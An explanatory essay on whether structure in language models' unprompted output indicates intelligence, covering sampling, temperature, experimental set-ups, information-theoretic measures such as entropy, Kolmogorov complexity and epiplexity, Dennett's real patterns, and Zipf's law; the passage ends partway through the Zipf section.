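# Whether structure in an AI system's unprompted output shows intelligence

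## What is being asked, and how a model writes text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text and writes by repeatedly choosing a piece according to those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People normally give them a request, such as a question to answer, a document to summarise or a bug to fix. Researchers have also begun to record what the models write without a request, and the text is mostly intelligible, with subjects, styles and recurring themes. Some observers take this structure as a sign of intelligence, meaning an ability to solve varied and new problems (consciousness is a separate matter). Whether the structure supports that conclusion depends on how the model produces the text.

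Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 pieces of such text from sixteen models. They gave each model a few words with no topic in them, such as "Actually," or "Shall we explore something?", and let it continue. A model from Meta's Llama family continued one of these openings with what looks like the third part of a story, though nobody had asked for one: "Kerry was skeptical, but Jimmy could see the desperation in Aisling's eyes." Jimmy then asks about some dreams, and Aisling tells him that she sees the children.

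This text could come from a mind that invented three people and kept track of which of them was frightened, or from a model reproducing the statistics of the large amount of fiction in its training text. Researchers have expressed both attitudes. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used free conversations between two copies of the model to look for "preferences that may exist independent from interactions with human users", though it was careful to claim little about what lay behind them. Kwon and Zou attributed their samples to a probability distribution that the models acquired in training. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, also thought his agents' musings were more likely to come from training data and architecture than from real self-awareness.

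The two readings conflict less than they seem to. "Statistics" can mean a table of letter counts or whatever a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers computes. Calling the network's computation statistics does not establish what the network can do.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. The model in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program running the model then generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 selects "all", one from 0.44 up to 0.77 selects "the", and so on. If the number selects "all", the program adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase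 to get new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. The program repeats these steps for each new token.

That loop stops when the program draws a special token that marks the end of a text, or when the output reaches a length limit, which Kwon and Zou set at 4,096 tokens. The network returns probabilities for any input, even an uninformative one, so the program always has something to draw from, and the appearance of text is no evidence of a wish to write. The loop also contains no outline. If a plan for Aisling's story exists outside the words already written, it must be in the computation that produces the probabilities.

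The experimenter controls how adventurous the draws are through a setting with the name temperature. The network first gives every candidate token a raw score. The program divides each score by the temperature *T*, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the result, and rescales so that everything adds up to 1:

probability of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the scores double before the exponential is taken, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they flatten to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking stays the same, but the weaker candidates are chosen more often as the temperature rises. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture notes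 by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), says that peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. In its sample at temperature 3, a professor is on the phone in a dialect that sounds like Russian from "one half a planet west".

So some of the order in a piece of output comes from a dial. Kwon and Zou ran their models at 1. Szeider ran his between 0 and 0.2, where one would expect repeated runs of the same model to resemble each other whatever the model is like. (The dial does not explain everything. One of his models, Grok 4, ran at 0 and still behaved in three different ways in three runs.)

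The scores come from training. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and a computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin report that one model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. They also point out that predicting tokens teaches a network more than word order, since a network that predicts the last word of "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little arithmetic.

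Further training turns this network, which can continue text of any kind, into an assistant. Developers train it on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions, each paired with a suitable response, and then train it to give answers people prefer and to work through problems. All sixteen of Kwon and Zou's models had gone through some version of this, so even their least constrained output comes from networks extensively trained to answer people.

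### Degrees of "unprompted"

Researchers use "unprompted", or a similar term, for at least five set-ups, all of which still include some kind of instruction.

It is hard to give a chat model an empty input, which would seem to be the purest way to get unprompted output. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. *Magpie* (2024) harvests training data by prompting chat models "with nothing", but even there the model receives the marker that opens the user's turn. The most likely text to follow that marker is a user's request, so the model writes one. Ordinary chat products also add a system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as text that the developer silently places before whatever the user types. In their minimal example, it casts the model as "a helpful and knowledgeable assistant".

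Kwon and Zou's method uses topic-neutral openings. They wrote 36 openings in six styles, from "You know," to a bare question mark, and left out the chat template. With the template, models tended to respond to "Let's think step by step." by asking what the user wanted to think about. The template also narrowed what models wrote on a set theme. Asked for a metaphor about time, fourteen models mostly produced rivers and weavers with the template. Without it, they also produced mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. The openings name no subject, but several imply a genre. For example, "This study analyzes" sounds like the start of a research abstract. Openings in that style led to more medicine and biology, while punctuation and the step-by-step phrases led to more mathematics and code.

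From the second token onwards, every model conditions on what it has just written. This starts to matter when a run gets long, or when an experimenter pastes a finished output back in as the next input. After a few hundred tokens, the original "Actually," is a tiny part of the input, and the model's own first sentences have the most influence on what follows. A text that began with Aisling's dreams continues as a story. The only remaining instructions are whatever the model happened to sample early on and any wording the experimenter adds around the text on each pass.

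In self-play, two copies of one model talk to each other. Anthropic started its conversations with lines such as "You have complete freedom". In one transcript it published, the first message greets "another AI model", so the copy seems to have had some information about its partner. Both copies also have the same training as obliging assistants. The experimenters partly determined the length of the conversations, too. Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, while the conversations in which Anthropic counted words ran to thirty.

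An agent told to do what it wants gets the most instruction of all. (An agent is a language model inside a program that runs it repeatedly and lets it use tools.) In a message that ended with "Enjoy!", Szeider told the agents that they had no external task, were "designed for continuous exploration" and must "proactively choose what to explore". They also learned that they had a lasting memory and an operator to write to, and that each final response would come back to them as a private note. An agent that then builds a research project or examines its own nature is more or less following that message. The operator could also steer the agents. When one running on Google's Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent chose emergence as its first topic.

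Unprompted output can therefore only mean text for which no user set a task or topic. The model may still have been given anything from a question mark to a page of encouragement, and these leave very different amounts for it to decide, so any claim about what models do "by themselves" needs to include a description of the set-up.

### Readable text from counting

The draw-and-append loop is much older than neural networks. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) treated a message source as a process that picks one symbol after another according to probabilities. To show how close such a process could come to a real language, he built a series of approximations to English from 26 letters and a space, each using a little more of the statistics of English than the last.

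| What the process takes into account | Start of Shannon's sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all 27 symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| How common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
| Which letter follows which | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE |
| Which letter follows each pair of letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
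| Which word follows which | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Producing the later rows took almost no thought. For the letter pairs, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He opened it at another page, read until he found that letter, and wrote down the one after it. He then repeated the process with the new letter. He produced the rows below in a similar way. A clerk who knew no English but could recognise the letters could have done the work.

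Yet the last row is nearly readable. Shannon observed that the samples hold together over about twice the range the process considers, so a rule covering only pairs of words produces runs of four or more that fit easily into ordinary sentences. One ten-word stretch, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", struck him as "not at all unreasonable", although no step of the procedure concerned attacks or writers.

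A modern language model uses the same loop as Shannon's procedure, but its probabilities come from a different source. Counting soon becomes impractical because 27 symbols make 729 possible pairs and 19,683 possible triples, and there are far more words than letters. Shannon ended his series at pairs of words, remarking that the labour of the next stage would be enormous. A language model computes its probabilities with a network that can take in tens or hundreds of thousands of words of preceding text, nearly all of it in combinations that nobody has ever counted. The 1948 samples do establish that a process with no grasp of what it is producing can produce readable structure, so readability alone cannot show that such a grasp exists.

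### Three separate questions

People struck by a piece of machine text tend to ask three questions at once: whether it has a pattern, whether they can understand it, and whether intelligence produced it. The answers can differ.

A pattern is a regularity that allows a description shorter than the data itself. Shannon describes a source that produces only three letters. After an A, it produces B four times out of five and C the rest of the time. A sample of its output is ABBABABABABABABBBABBBBBAB. Anyone who knows the rule can guess the next letter better than chance, so the pattern is real, even though there is nothing in it to understand.

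A text is intelligible when some reader can assign it a meaning, so intelligibility depends on both the text and the reader. A reader of English can make sense of parts of the word-pair sample, but supplies many of the connections. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. He granted that messages usually have meaning but called it irrelevant to the engineering problem of reproducing at one end of a line a message selected at the other.

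Suppose an engineer writes a careful letter and encrypts it well. To anyone without the key, it looks like the first row of the table, with no pattern to find and no meaning to read, even though an intelligent person wrote it. Decrypting the letter restores the pattern and the meaning but doesn't change who wrote it. The question of intelligence is therefore about a text's history, and examining the text more closely may not settle it either way.

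The intelligence reflected in a text may also come from people rather than from the machine that produced it. Shannon's clerk needed no intelligence, but people had written the book he was copying from, and some of the order in their sentences came through in his word pairs. A language model has learned from vastly more human writing, its developers have shaped how it responds, and somebody wrote the opening or the system prompt. A text can owe its good sense to any of these people, which leaves open what the machine contributed.

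Aisling's story is patterned and intelligible, which leaves the third question. A process that remembers only the previous word would have needed luck to keep her dreams and Jimmy's question in their places across several sentences, so the Llama model is doing more than counting word pairs. We can't tell from the story whether this amounts to solving varied and new problems, because the story posed no problem. What a model writes unprompted can also be a poor guide to its abilities. Kwon and Zou found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, but they saw no reliable sign that those models do worse than the other models on legal tests.

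## Measuring pattern and noise

If a text has a pattern, it can be described in less space than the text itself takes up, so one way to look for a pattern is to find the text's shortest description. Mathematicians have developed several versions of this method since the 1940s. Each has a defect that the next was meant to fix, and for some strings their results differ by a factor of thousands.

### Entropy and the shortest program

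Shannon's measure concerns how unpredictable a source is. An outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-eight chance carries three. Entropy is the average of this over everything the source could produce:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The textbook model's choice among four words after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of about 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if the four words were equally likely. No code can compress such choices to fewer bits, on average, than their entropy.

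The entropy formula uses only the probabilities of a source's outputs, so it can't rank two texts from the same source by how orderly they are. A fair coin is as likely to produce 1111111111 as 1001011100, and each sequence carries ten bits, though only the second looks like coin tossing. A machine that prints the same novel every time has an entropy of zero because its output is completely predictable. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, warns against judging structure by entropy, whether low or high. Low entropy means that the data are predictable, but they may be trivially so, and high-entropy data can follow rules that nobody has noticed yet.

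Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string. The complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. Changing the programming language changes the value by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can include an interpreter for the other language. A million alternating bits have very low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π/4, though they look patternless. Most long strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

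Random strings therefore have the highest Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, a file of coin flips is more complex than a file of the same size containing *Hamlet*.

The other problem is that no program can compute K. If one could, somebody could write a short program that computes K for every string in order and prints the first one whose K is above a million bits. This program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. In practice, people use the size of the file after compression with a program such as gzip as an upper limit on K. A file that shrinks has a pattern, but one that doesn't shrink may still have a pattern that the compressor wasn't built to find, as with the digits of π/4.

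### Separating the rule from the remainder

Random strings lose their lead if only part of the description counts. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed, divides the description of data *x* into a model *H* and whatever the model leaves unspecified:

L(x) = min over H of { L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H) }

A more elaborate model adds to the first term and has to earn those bits back in the second.

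In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) printed several small frames of 900 dots. Each frame had ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to form five black bars. His program then flipped some of the dots at random, from 1% in the cleanest frame to 50% in the worst. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send the rule for the bars, which takes a few dozen bits, and then the exceptions. If each dot flips independently, an ideal code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10%, 730 at 25% and 900 at 50%. In the cleaner frames, the rule and exceptions together take far fewer bits than the full list. In the worst frame, using the rule saves nothing, and no trace of the bars remains, although the same program printed it.

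Sophistication, a measure from the 1980s, counts only the rule part of a string's description. In a simple version, the sophistication of *x* is the length of the shortest program that describes a set of strings in which *x* is a typical member, meaning that picking out *x* takes about as many bits as picking out a random member. A sequence of coin flips is typical of the set of all strings of its length. That set has a very short description, so the sequence has low sophistication. A string of alternating bits also has low sophistication, because the set that contains only that string is just as easy to describe. A string would have high sophistication if every set in which it is typical needed a long description.

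Mathematicians can prove that strings of high sophistication exist, but they can't produce one and prove that it qualifies. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every sound formal system has some limit L such that it can't prove, for any particular string x, that the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is greater than L. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one that some string needs more than L bits, and then print that string. The string would then need only the short program, which contradicts the proof. High sophistication implies high Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies to proofs of high sophistication. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas leading AI models have encoded terabytes of information.

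Their more practical objection is that sophistication assumes unlimited computing time, which real readers and language models don't have. Given unlimited time, a lot of apparent complexity disappears. Two fluids make intricate swirls as they mix, but someone with enough time could reproduce them from short physical laws and a suitable starting state. The same person could read any ordinary encrypted letter by trying every key.

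### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore put a time limit into the definition. They call the result epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Their observer is a program P that can do two things within T steps: draw samples of the data, and calculate the probability of any string it receives. Among all programs that meet the time limit, they take the one with the smallest total description:

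P* = argmin over P of { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the number of bits needed, on average, to encode the data X using the program's probabilities. The two measures are the two parts of this minimum:

S_T(X) = |P*|  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T, the epiplexity, is the structure that an observer with time T can extract. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to that observer. If two programs tie, the shorter one counts. X is a random variable that usually represents a whole dataset. Like Shannon's entropy, these measures therefore don't strictly apply to a single page of text.

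The requirement to calculate probabilities is important in this definition because text can be easy to produce from a hidden starting point even when it is hard to work out how likely that text was. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that predicts the name of the murderer on the last page of a detective story must have worked it out from the evidence, but the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and written the evidence to fit. A short program that generates some data may therefore be no help in predicting it.

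Adding a time limit to sophistication gives every string roughly the same low value. This happens because a small program that runs any other program for a set time and then stops can serve as the "rule" for every string, with all the detail moved into the remainder.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and recording how much they improve. Before each training step, they record the network's loss, which is the number of bits it would need to encode the next piece of data. The loss falls as the network learns. Their simpler estimate adds up how far each loss lies above the final one:

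|P| ≈ Σᵢ ( log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) )

Pᵢ is the network before step *i*, Zᵢ is the training data at that step, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph, the formula gives the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. The bits below the line are those the network never learned to predict. The bits above it are those the network needed early in training but not later, because its parameters had come to encode the regularity.

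Suppose a network reads 5,000 tokens in blocks of 1,000 and predicts each one from a vocabulary of 256. If it gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability, its loss would be 8 bits per token. The losses below are made up and use the same unit.

| Data | Loss in blocks 1 to 5 | Area above final loss (structure) | Cost of another 5,000 tokens (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 bits | 40,000 bits |
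| One phrase repeated | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 500 bits | 0 bits |
| Prose | 7, 5.5, 4.5, 4, 4 | 5,000 bits | 20,000 bits |

For the prose, the average losses on the five blocks are 3, 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 bits per token above the final loss. These add up to 5, and multiplying by the 1,000 tokens in each block gives 5,000 bits. The network learns nothing from the random tokens and learns the repeated phrase almost at once, so both have little structure by this measure.

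A real estimate also requires searching over network sizes and training lengths for the best total within the time limit. Even then, Finzi and colleagues say the method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, which guarantees nothing about the difference, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time allowed. They also give a stricter method, in which a second network learns from text that the first one generates and the count depends on how far their predictions differ. This method takes two to ten times as long and typically gives values several times smaller, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly by structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally yields a measure that needs little enough compute to use on each training batch. At present, epiplexity estimates are more useful for ranking datasets than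 for counting bits exactly.

### Four sources of a million bits

The differences between the measures are easiest to see on four sources that each produce a million bits. The first alternates 0 and 1, starting with either at random. The second tosses a fair coin for each bit. The third is a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator, a program that uses a fixed rule to stretch a short random seed (here 256 bits) into a long sequence. The fourth is English text, encoded at eight bits per character.

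| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy, H_T | Epiplexity, S_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating bits | 1 bit | About 1 bit | Length of a very short program |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Length of a very short program |
| Generator with 256-bit seed | 256 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Length of a very short program |
| English text | Unknown, perhaps around 100,000 bits | A few hundred thousand bits | Thousands to tens of thousands of bits |

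The English figures are rough. A million bits is 125,000 characters, about the length of a novella. Ordinary compression programs reduce plain English to about a third of its size, so an observer who starts with no English would still need a few hundred thousand bits. For the rule part, a table of probabilities for Shannon's 729 letter pairs takes about 7,300 bits, at ten bits an entry. Over 125,000 characters, it saves tens of thousands of bits compared with knowing only how common each letter is. Better models save more bits but take more bits to describe. A longer text can justify a longer program because there is more text to save bits on, so epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data.

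Finzi and colleagues measured much larger datasets, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity, chess games came next, and small images had the least, with over 99% of their information random. Even in the web text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information. Most of the information in ordinary prose is detail that even a reader who knows the language perfectly couldn't have guessed.

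In the generator's row, the Shannon entropy is 256 bits because the seed is the only thing left to chance. The Kolmogorov complexity is low as well, since the generator's program and the seed together reproduce everything. But an observer who doesn't have the seed needs nearly the full million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a secure generator G stretches *k* random bits into *n* bits, then

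n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c  and  S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k)

U_k stands for the random seed and *c* for a small constant. "Poly" means that the observer's running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in the length of the data. ε(k) is the largest advantage that any such observer can have in telling the generator's output from coin flips. In a secure generator, it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the seed gets longer. The output therefore looks almost wholly random and contains almost nothing to learn, since the observer's best program is the one for coin flips.

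The proof assumes that a fast program P could do better. Coin tossing gives every string of *n* bits the probability 2⁻ⁿ. One could turn P into a detector that goes off whenever P gives a string at least 1,024 times that probability. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so this can happen for at most one string in 1,024, and real coin flips would set off the detector less than 0.1% of the time. If the generator's output set it off noticeably more often, the detector would distinguish that output from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure. Repeating this argument for every threshold shows that the average saving is at most a bit or two, plus the nε(k) that imperfect security allows.

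All of this assumes that secure generators exist. Cryptographers can build them from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no polynomial-time program can reverse except with negligible probability. Modern cryptography relies on such functions, but no one has proved that they exist. The theorem also describes what happens as seeds grow, so it can guide the use of a fixed 256-bit seed but does not guarantee security at that length. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, or about 10⁷⁷.

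Knowing how the generator works doesn't help the observer predict the sequence, because a secure generator must stay unpredictable even to people who know its design. If the observer also learns the seed, H_T drops from about a million bits to almost none, although the sequence is the same. Whether the sequence is noise therefore depends on what the observer knows and how long the observer can compute.

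The random number that picks each token in a language model's output also normally comes from a generator of this sort. JAX, a software library for training AI models, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Finzi and colleagues point out that the model, the prompt and the seed therefore determine the generated text. Someone with all three could in principle regenerate the story about Aisling word for word, while everyone else would find many of its words unpredictable.

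### Simple rules that produce objects

An observer learns little from alternating bits, which are too easy to predict, or from the generator's output, which is too hard. Finzi and colleagues studied cases between these extremes using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so each rule takes eight bits to write down, and there are only 256 rules. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

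With rule 15, which behaves periodically, the loss fell quickly, and measured randomness and structure were both low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, the time-bounded entropy was at its maximum, and the epiplexity was negligible. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, so there was a lot to learn, and a fair amount stayed unpredictable. All three rules are eight bits long and ran for the same number of steps.

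The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life makes it easier to see what an observer could be learning. It uses a grid of square cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. At the next tick, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. These rules are the entire physics of the grid, so anyone who applies them to every cell can predict the grid's future perfectly.

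A person watching the grid soon notices objects. Three cells in a line flip between horizontal and vertical forever. A glider, a group of five cells, changes shape and returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. A larger configuration called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. The rule doesn't include any of these objects or even movement, since cells stay in place and only switch on and off. The objects also behave less reliably than the cells. Dennett notes that statements about them need a "usually", because stray debris can break a glider or an eater.

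Suppose an observer has to predict the grid a thousand ticks ahead but has no time to compute a thousand ticks. The rule alone is then of little use, and the observer does better to learn which objects exist, how fast they travel and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes a longer program than the rule does, so the epiplexity is higher for the slower observer. Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this difference. A faster and a slower observer need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the slower one needs more to predict many steps, by a margin that grows with the size of the system.

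They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition. Their evidence comes from rule 54, for which they trained one network to predict the final row directly and another to work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose with training, apparently because it was recognising more kinds of object. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had found the short rule. More computing power usually lets an observer extract more structure from data, but here it led to a much simpler account.

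### Who decides what is noise

Dennett holds that a real pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map (the dot-by-dot listing), "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description has to belong to a general scheme. Identifying one of the 900-dot frames by the single letter F only looks economical, because a scheme with a name for every possible frame needs names 900 bits long. The philosopher James McAllister reads Dennett as also requiring that a real pattern be projectable, meaning that it carries over to new cases.

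Under this criterion, people can easily miss a pattern that is there. If someone takes the frame with 10% noise, cuts its 900 bits into groups of four and writes each group as a hexadecimal digit, the bars are no longer visible and the result looks random. The output of a computer's random number generator also counts as patterned because, as Dennett remarks, he could send a friend a description of his generator and the friend could reproduce the whole series. If the generator is cryptographic, Finzi and colleagues would call the same series noise for any observer who has a realistic amount of time and lacks the seed. The two accounts agree about the mathematics but differ over whether to count descriptions that nobody could find. A reader trying to interpret an unfamiliar text can use only the descriptions that somebody could find.

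A pattern can be real even though observers choose what counts as noise, because their choice doesn't determine whether bets based on the pattern pay off. Dennett imagines Jones, who sees bars in a frame where a third of the dots are wrong and accepts the errors. Brown has found some order in those errors and gets only 5% of the dots wrong, but his calculations are much harder. He tells Jones that the bars are a mere appearance. Dennett responds by having both of them bet on the next dot. As long as each allows for his own error rate, both make money, and Jones may make more because his quicker method lets him place more bets. If the bars were an illusion, Jones would go broke. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose patterns have made money only for the people who sell them.

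Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that this idea of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to give Dennett the account he wanted of the beliefs we attribute to people when we predict their behaviour. The objection has some force for beliefs, because two interpreters can both predict a person's behaviour successfully and still disagree about what she believes. It is weaker when the criterion is applied only to dots or letters, where the only question is whether the data have any regularity to exploit.

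A message can also be meaningful and still look like noise. Any regularity in a message can be used to shorten it, so a message that is as short as possible has no regularities left for an outsider to find. *The Physical Limits of Communication* (Lachmann, Newman and Moore, 2004) extended this result from Shannon's theory to radio waves and light. It considers a sender who wants to convey as much information as possible with a fixed amount of energy. The calculation is the same as the one physicists use for radiation in thermal equilibrium, so the most efficient transmission has the spectrum of a black body, an ideal object that radiates only because it is warm. A receiver who didn't know the format couldn't tell the message from thermal radiation, because the sender could have used any remaining regularity to convey more information with the same energy.

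Lachmann and colleagues called this a thought experiment and didn't show how to build such a transmitter. Later work on communication between stars gives reasons to doubt that a real one would be so well hidden. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) notes that almost no bright object in the sky is a perfect black body, so a perfect one would attract attention. A practical sender would also skip the frequencies that interstellar gas and dust absorb, which would leave sharp edges in the spectrum where natural sources fade gradually. Astronomers might therefore recognise the transmission as artificial without being able to read it, but a receiver who knew less about stars would hear only noise.

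### The structure and its maker

None of these measures depends on who or what produced the data. The engineer's encrypted letter and a perfectly efficient radio message both have almost no epiplexity for an outsider, even though intelligent authors wrote them. The output of rule 54 has a great deal of epiplexity, even though it comes from applying an eight-bit rule repeatedly.

A large amount of structure in data may not need a comparable amount in whatever made them. Finzi and colleagues tested this with a program that produces sequences of eight symbols, using a table of how likely each symbol is to follow another. They showed the models part of the table and hid the rest. To predict well, the models had to use the visible part and infer the hidden part from the sequence, whereas the program had the whole table and inferred nothing. The models learned to do both, and the measured epiplexity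 was higher than when the whole table was either visible or hidden.

The order in which data is presented also affects how much structure a model extracts from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same large collection of recorded chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. Given enough computing power, the models extracted more structure from the second format, probably because they had to reconstruct how the game could have reached that position.

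Epiplexity is meant for a different purpose, which is to help developers choose data from which a model can learn a lot, and later researchers have used it that way. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses it to select among kinds of training data. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses it to look for material that is neither too simple nor too hard for the model learning from it. A developer can do either without knowing whether a person, a language model or a cellular automaton produced the material.

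The two measures distinguish kinds of unprompted text that entropy alone would place on a single scale. A model stuck on one phrase produces text with little structure and little noise. At a very high temperature, the same model produces text with little structure and a lot of noise. A large collection of stories like Aisling's has a substantial amount of both. But the amount of structure doesn't show how much of it the model worked out and how much came from its training text.

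## Statistical tests for language and their false positives

Archaeologists and linguists sometimes have to judge whether a sequence of signs is language before anyone can read it. They can compute a statistic that known languages share and check whether the sequence shares it. Anyone can apply the same tests to a machine's output, but the tests have a poor record because many processes unrelated to language produce the same values.

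### Zipf's law and the random typist

The best-known test uses only word counts. Count how often each word occurs in a text, then give the commonest word rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on. Zipf's law, which takes its name from the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, is that the frequency *f* of a word falls roughly in proportion to its rank *r*:

f(r) ∝ 1 / rᵅ, with α close to 1

Under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. On a graph of frequency against rank with logarithmic scales, the points lie near a straight line with a slope of about −1, and people have taken such a line as a sign of language. *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) reports that all languages follow the law approximately, even Meroitic, an extinct language that nobody has translated. *Large-Scale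 Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tests three versions of the law on more than 30,000 English texts, and even the most successful version passed a strict test of fit on only a little over 40% of them.

Suppose someone hits keys at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, each with a probability of 1/27. Any run of letters between spaces counts as a word. To type a particular word of *k* letters, the typist must hit *k* particular keys and then the space bar, so each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer. Each extra letter also multiplies the number of possible words by 26.

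| Word length | Different words | Ranks | Probability of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 26 | 1 to 26 | 1 in 702 |
| 2 letters | 676 | 27 to 702 | 1 in 18,954 |
| 3 letters | 17,576 | 703 to 18,278 | 1 in 511,758 |

Going down one row multiplies the typical rank by about 26 and divides the frequency by 27. For the frequency to fall as 1/rᵅ, 26ᵅ must therefore equal 27, which gives

α = ln 27 / ln 26 ≈ 1.01

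This is very close to the value for English. The psychologist George Miller made the argument famous in 1957, following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, and Wentian Li gave another derivation in 1992. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, derives the exponent for any alphabet of *m* equally likely letters and any probability *q* of a space:

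α = 1 − ln(1 − q) / ln m

The result hardly depends on the details. With 26 letters, a typist who hits the space bar 30% of the time still gets an exponent of only about 1.11.

Piantadosi divides a large collection of American English at the letter "e" instead of at spaces, which turns "I ate a enchilada for easter" into fragments such as "nchilada for". The frequencies of these fragments also come close to Zipf's law, so a close fit doesn't require the units to be real words.

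### What the typist gets wrong

The random typist is an example of a null model, a simple process that lacks the property in question and so shows how much of a pattern can arise without it. A null model is a serious rival explanation only if it matches the data, and the typist matches English badly. All 26 one-letter words are equally common, and each additional letter makes a word 27 times rarer, so the graph falls in steps. The usual derivations hide these steps by giving one typical rank to all words of the same length. The typist's most common words also each account for only one word in 702, whereas "the" accounts for roughly one in sixteen in ordinary English.

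Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, tested whether random typing reproduces the word rank distribution of ten English works, including *Hamlet*, *Moby-Dick* and *Ulysses*. For each work, they generated random texts with the same number of words and compared vocabulary size, average rank and the spread of the ranks. Some random texts used every character equally often, while others copied the work's own frequency of spaces or of every character. Every type of random text differed from every work on all three measures, and even the closest match was more than 36 standard deviations away from the real value. The texts that copied a book's character frequencies contained far too many different words. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* uses only 2,574 different words in a text of 27,342, because Lewis Carroll kept reusing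 words he already knew.

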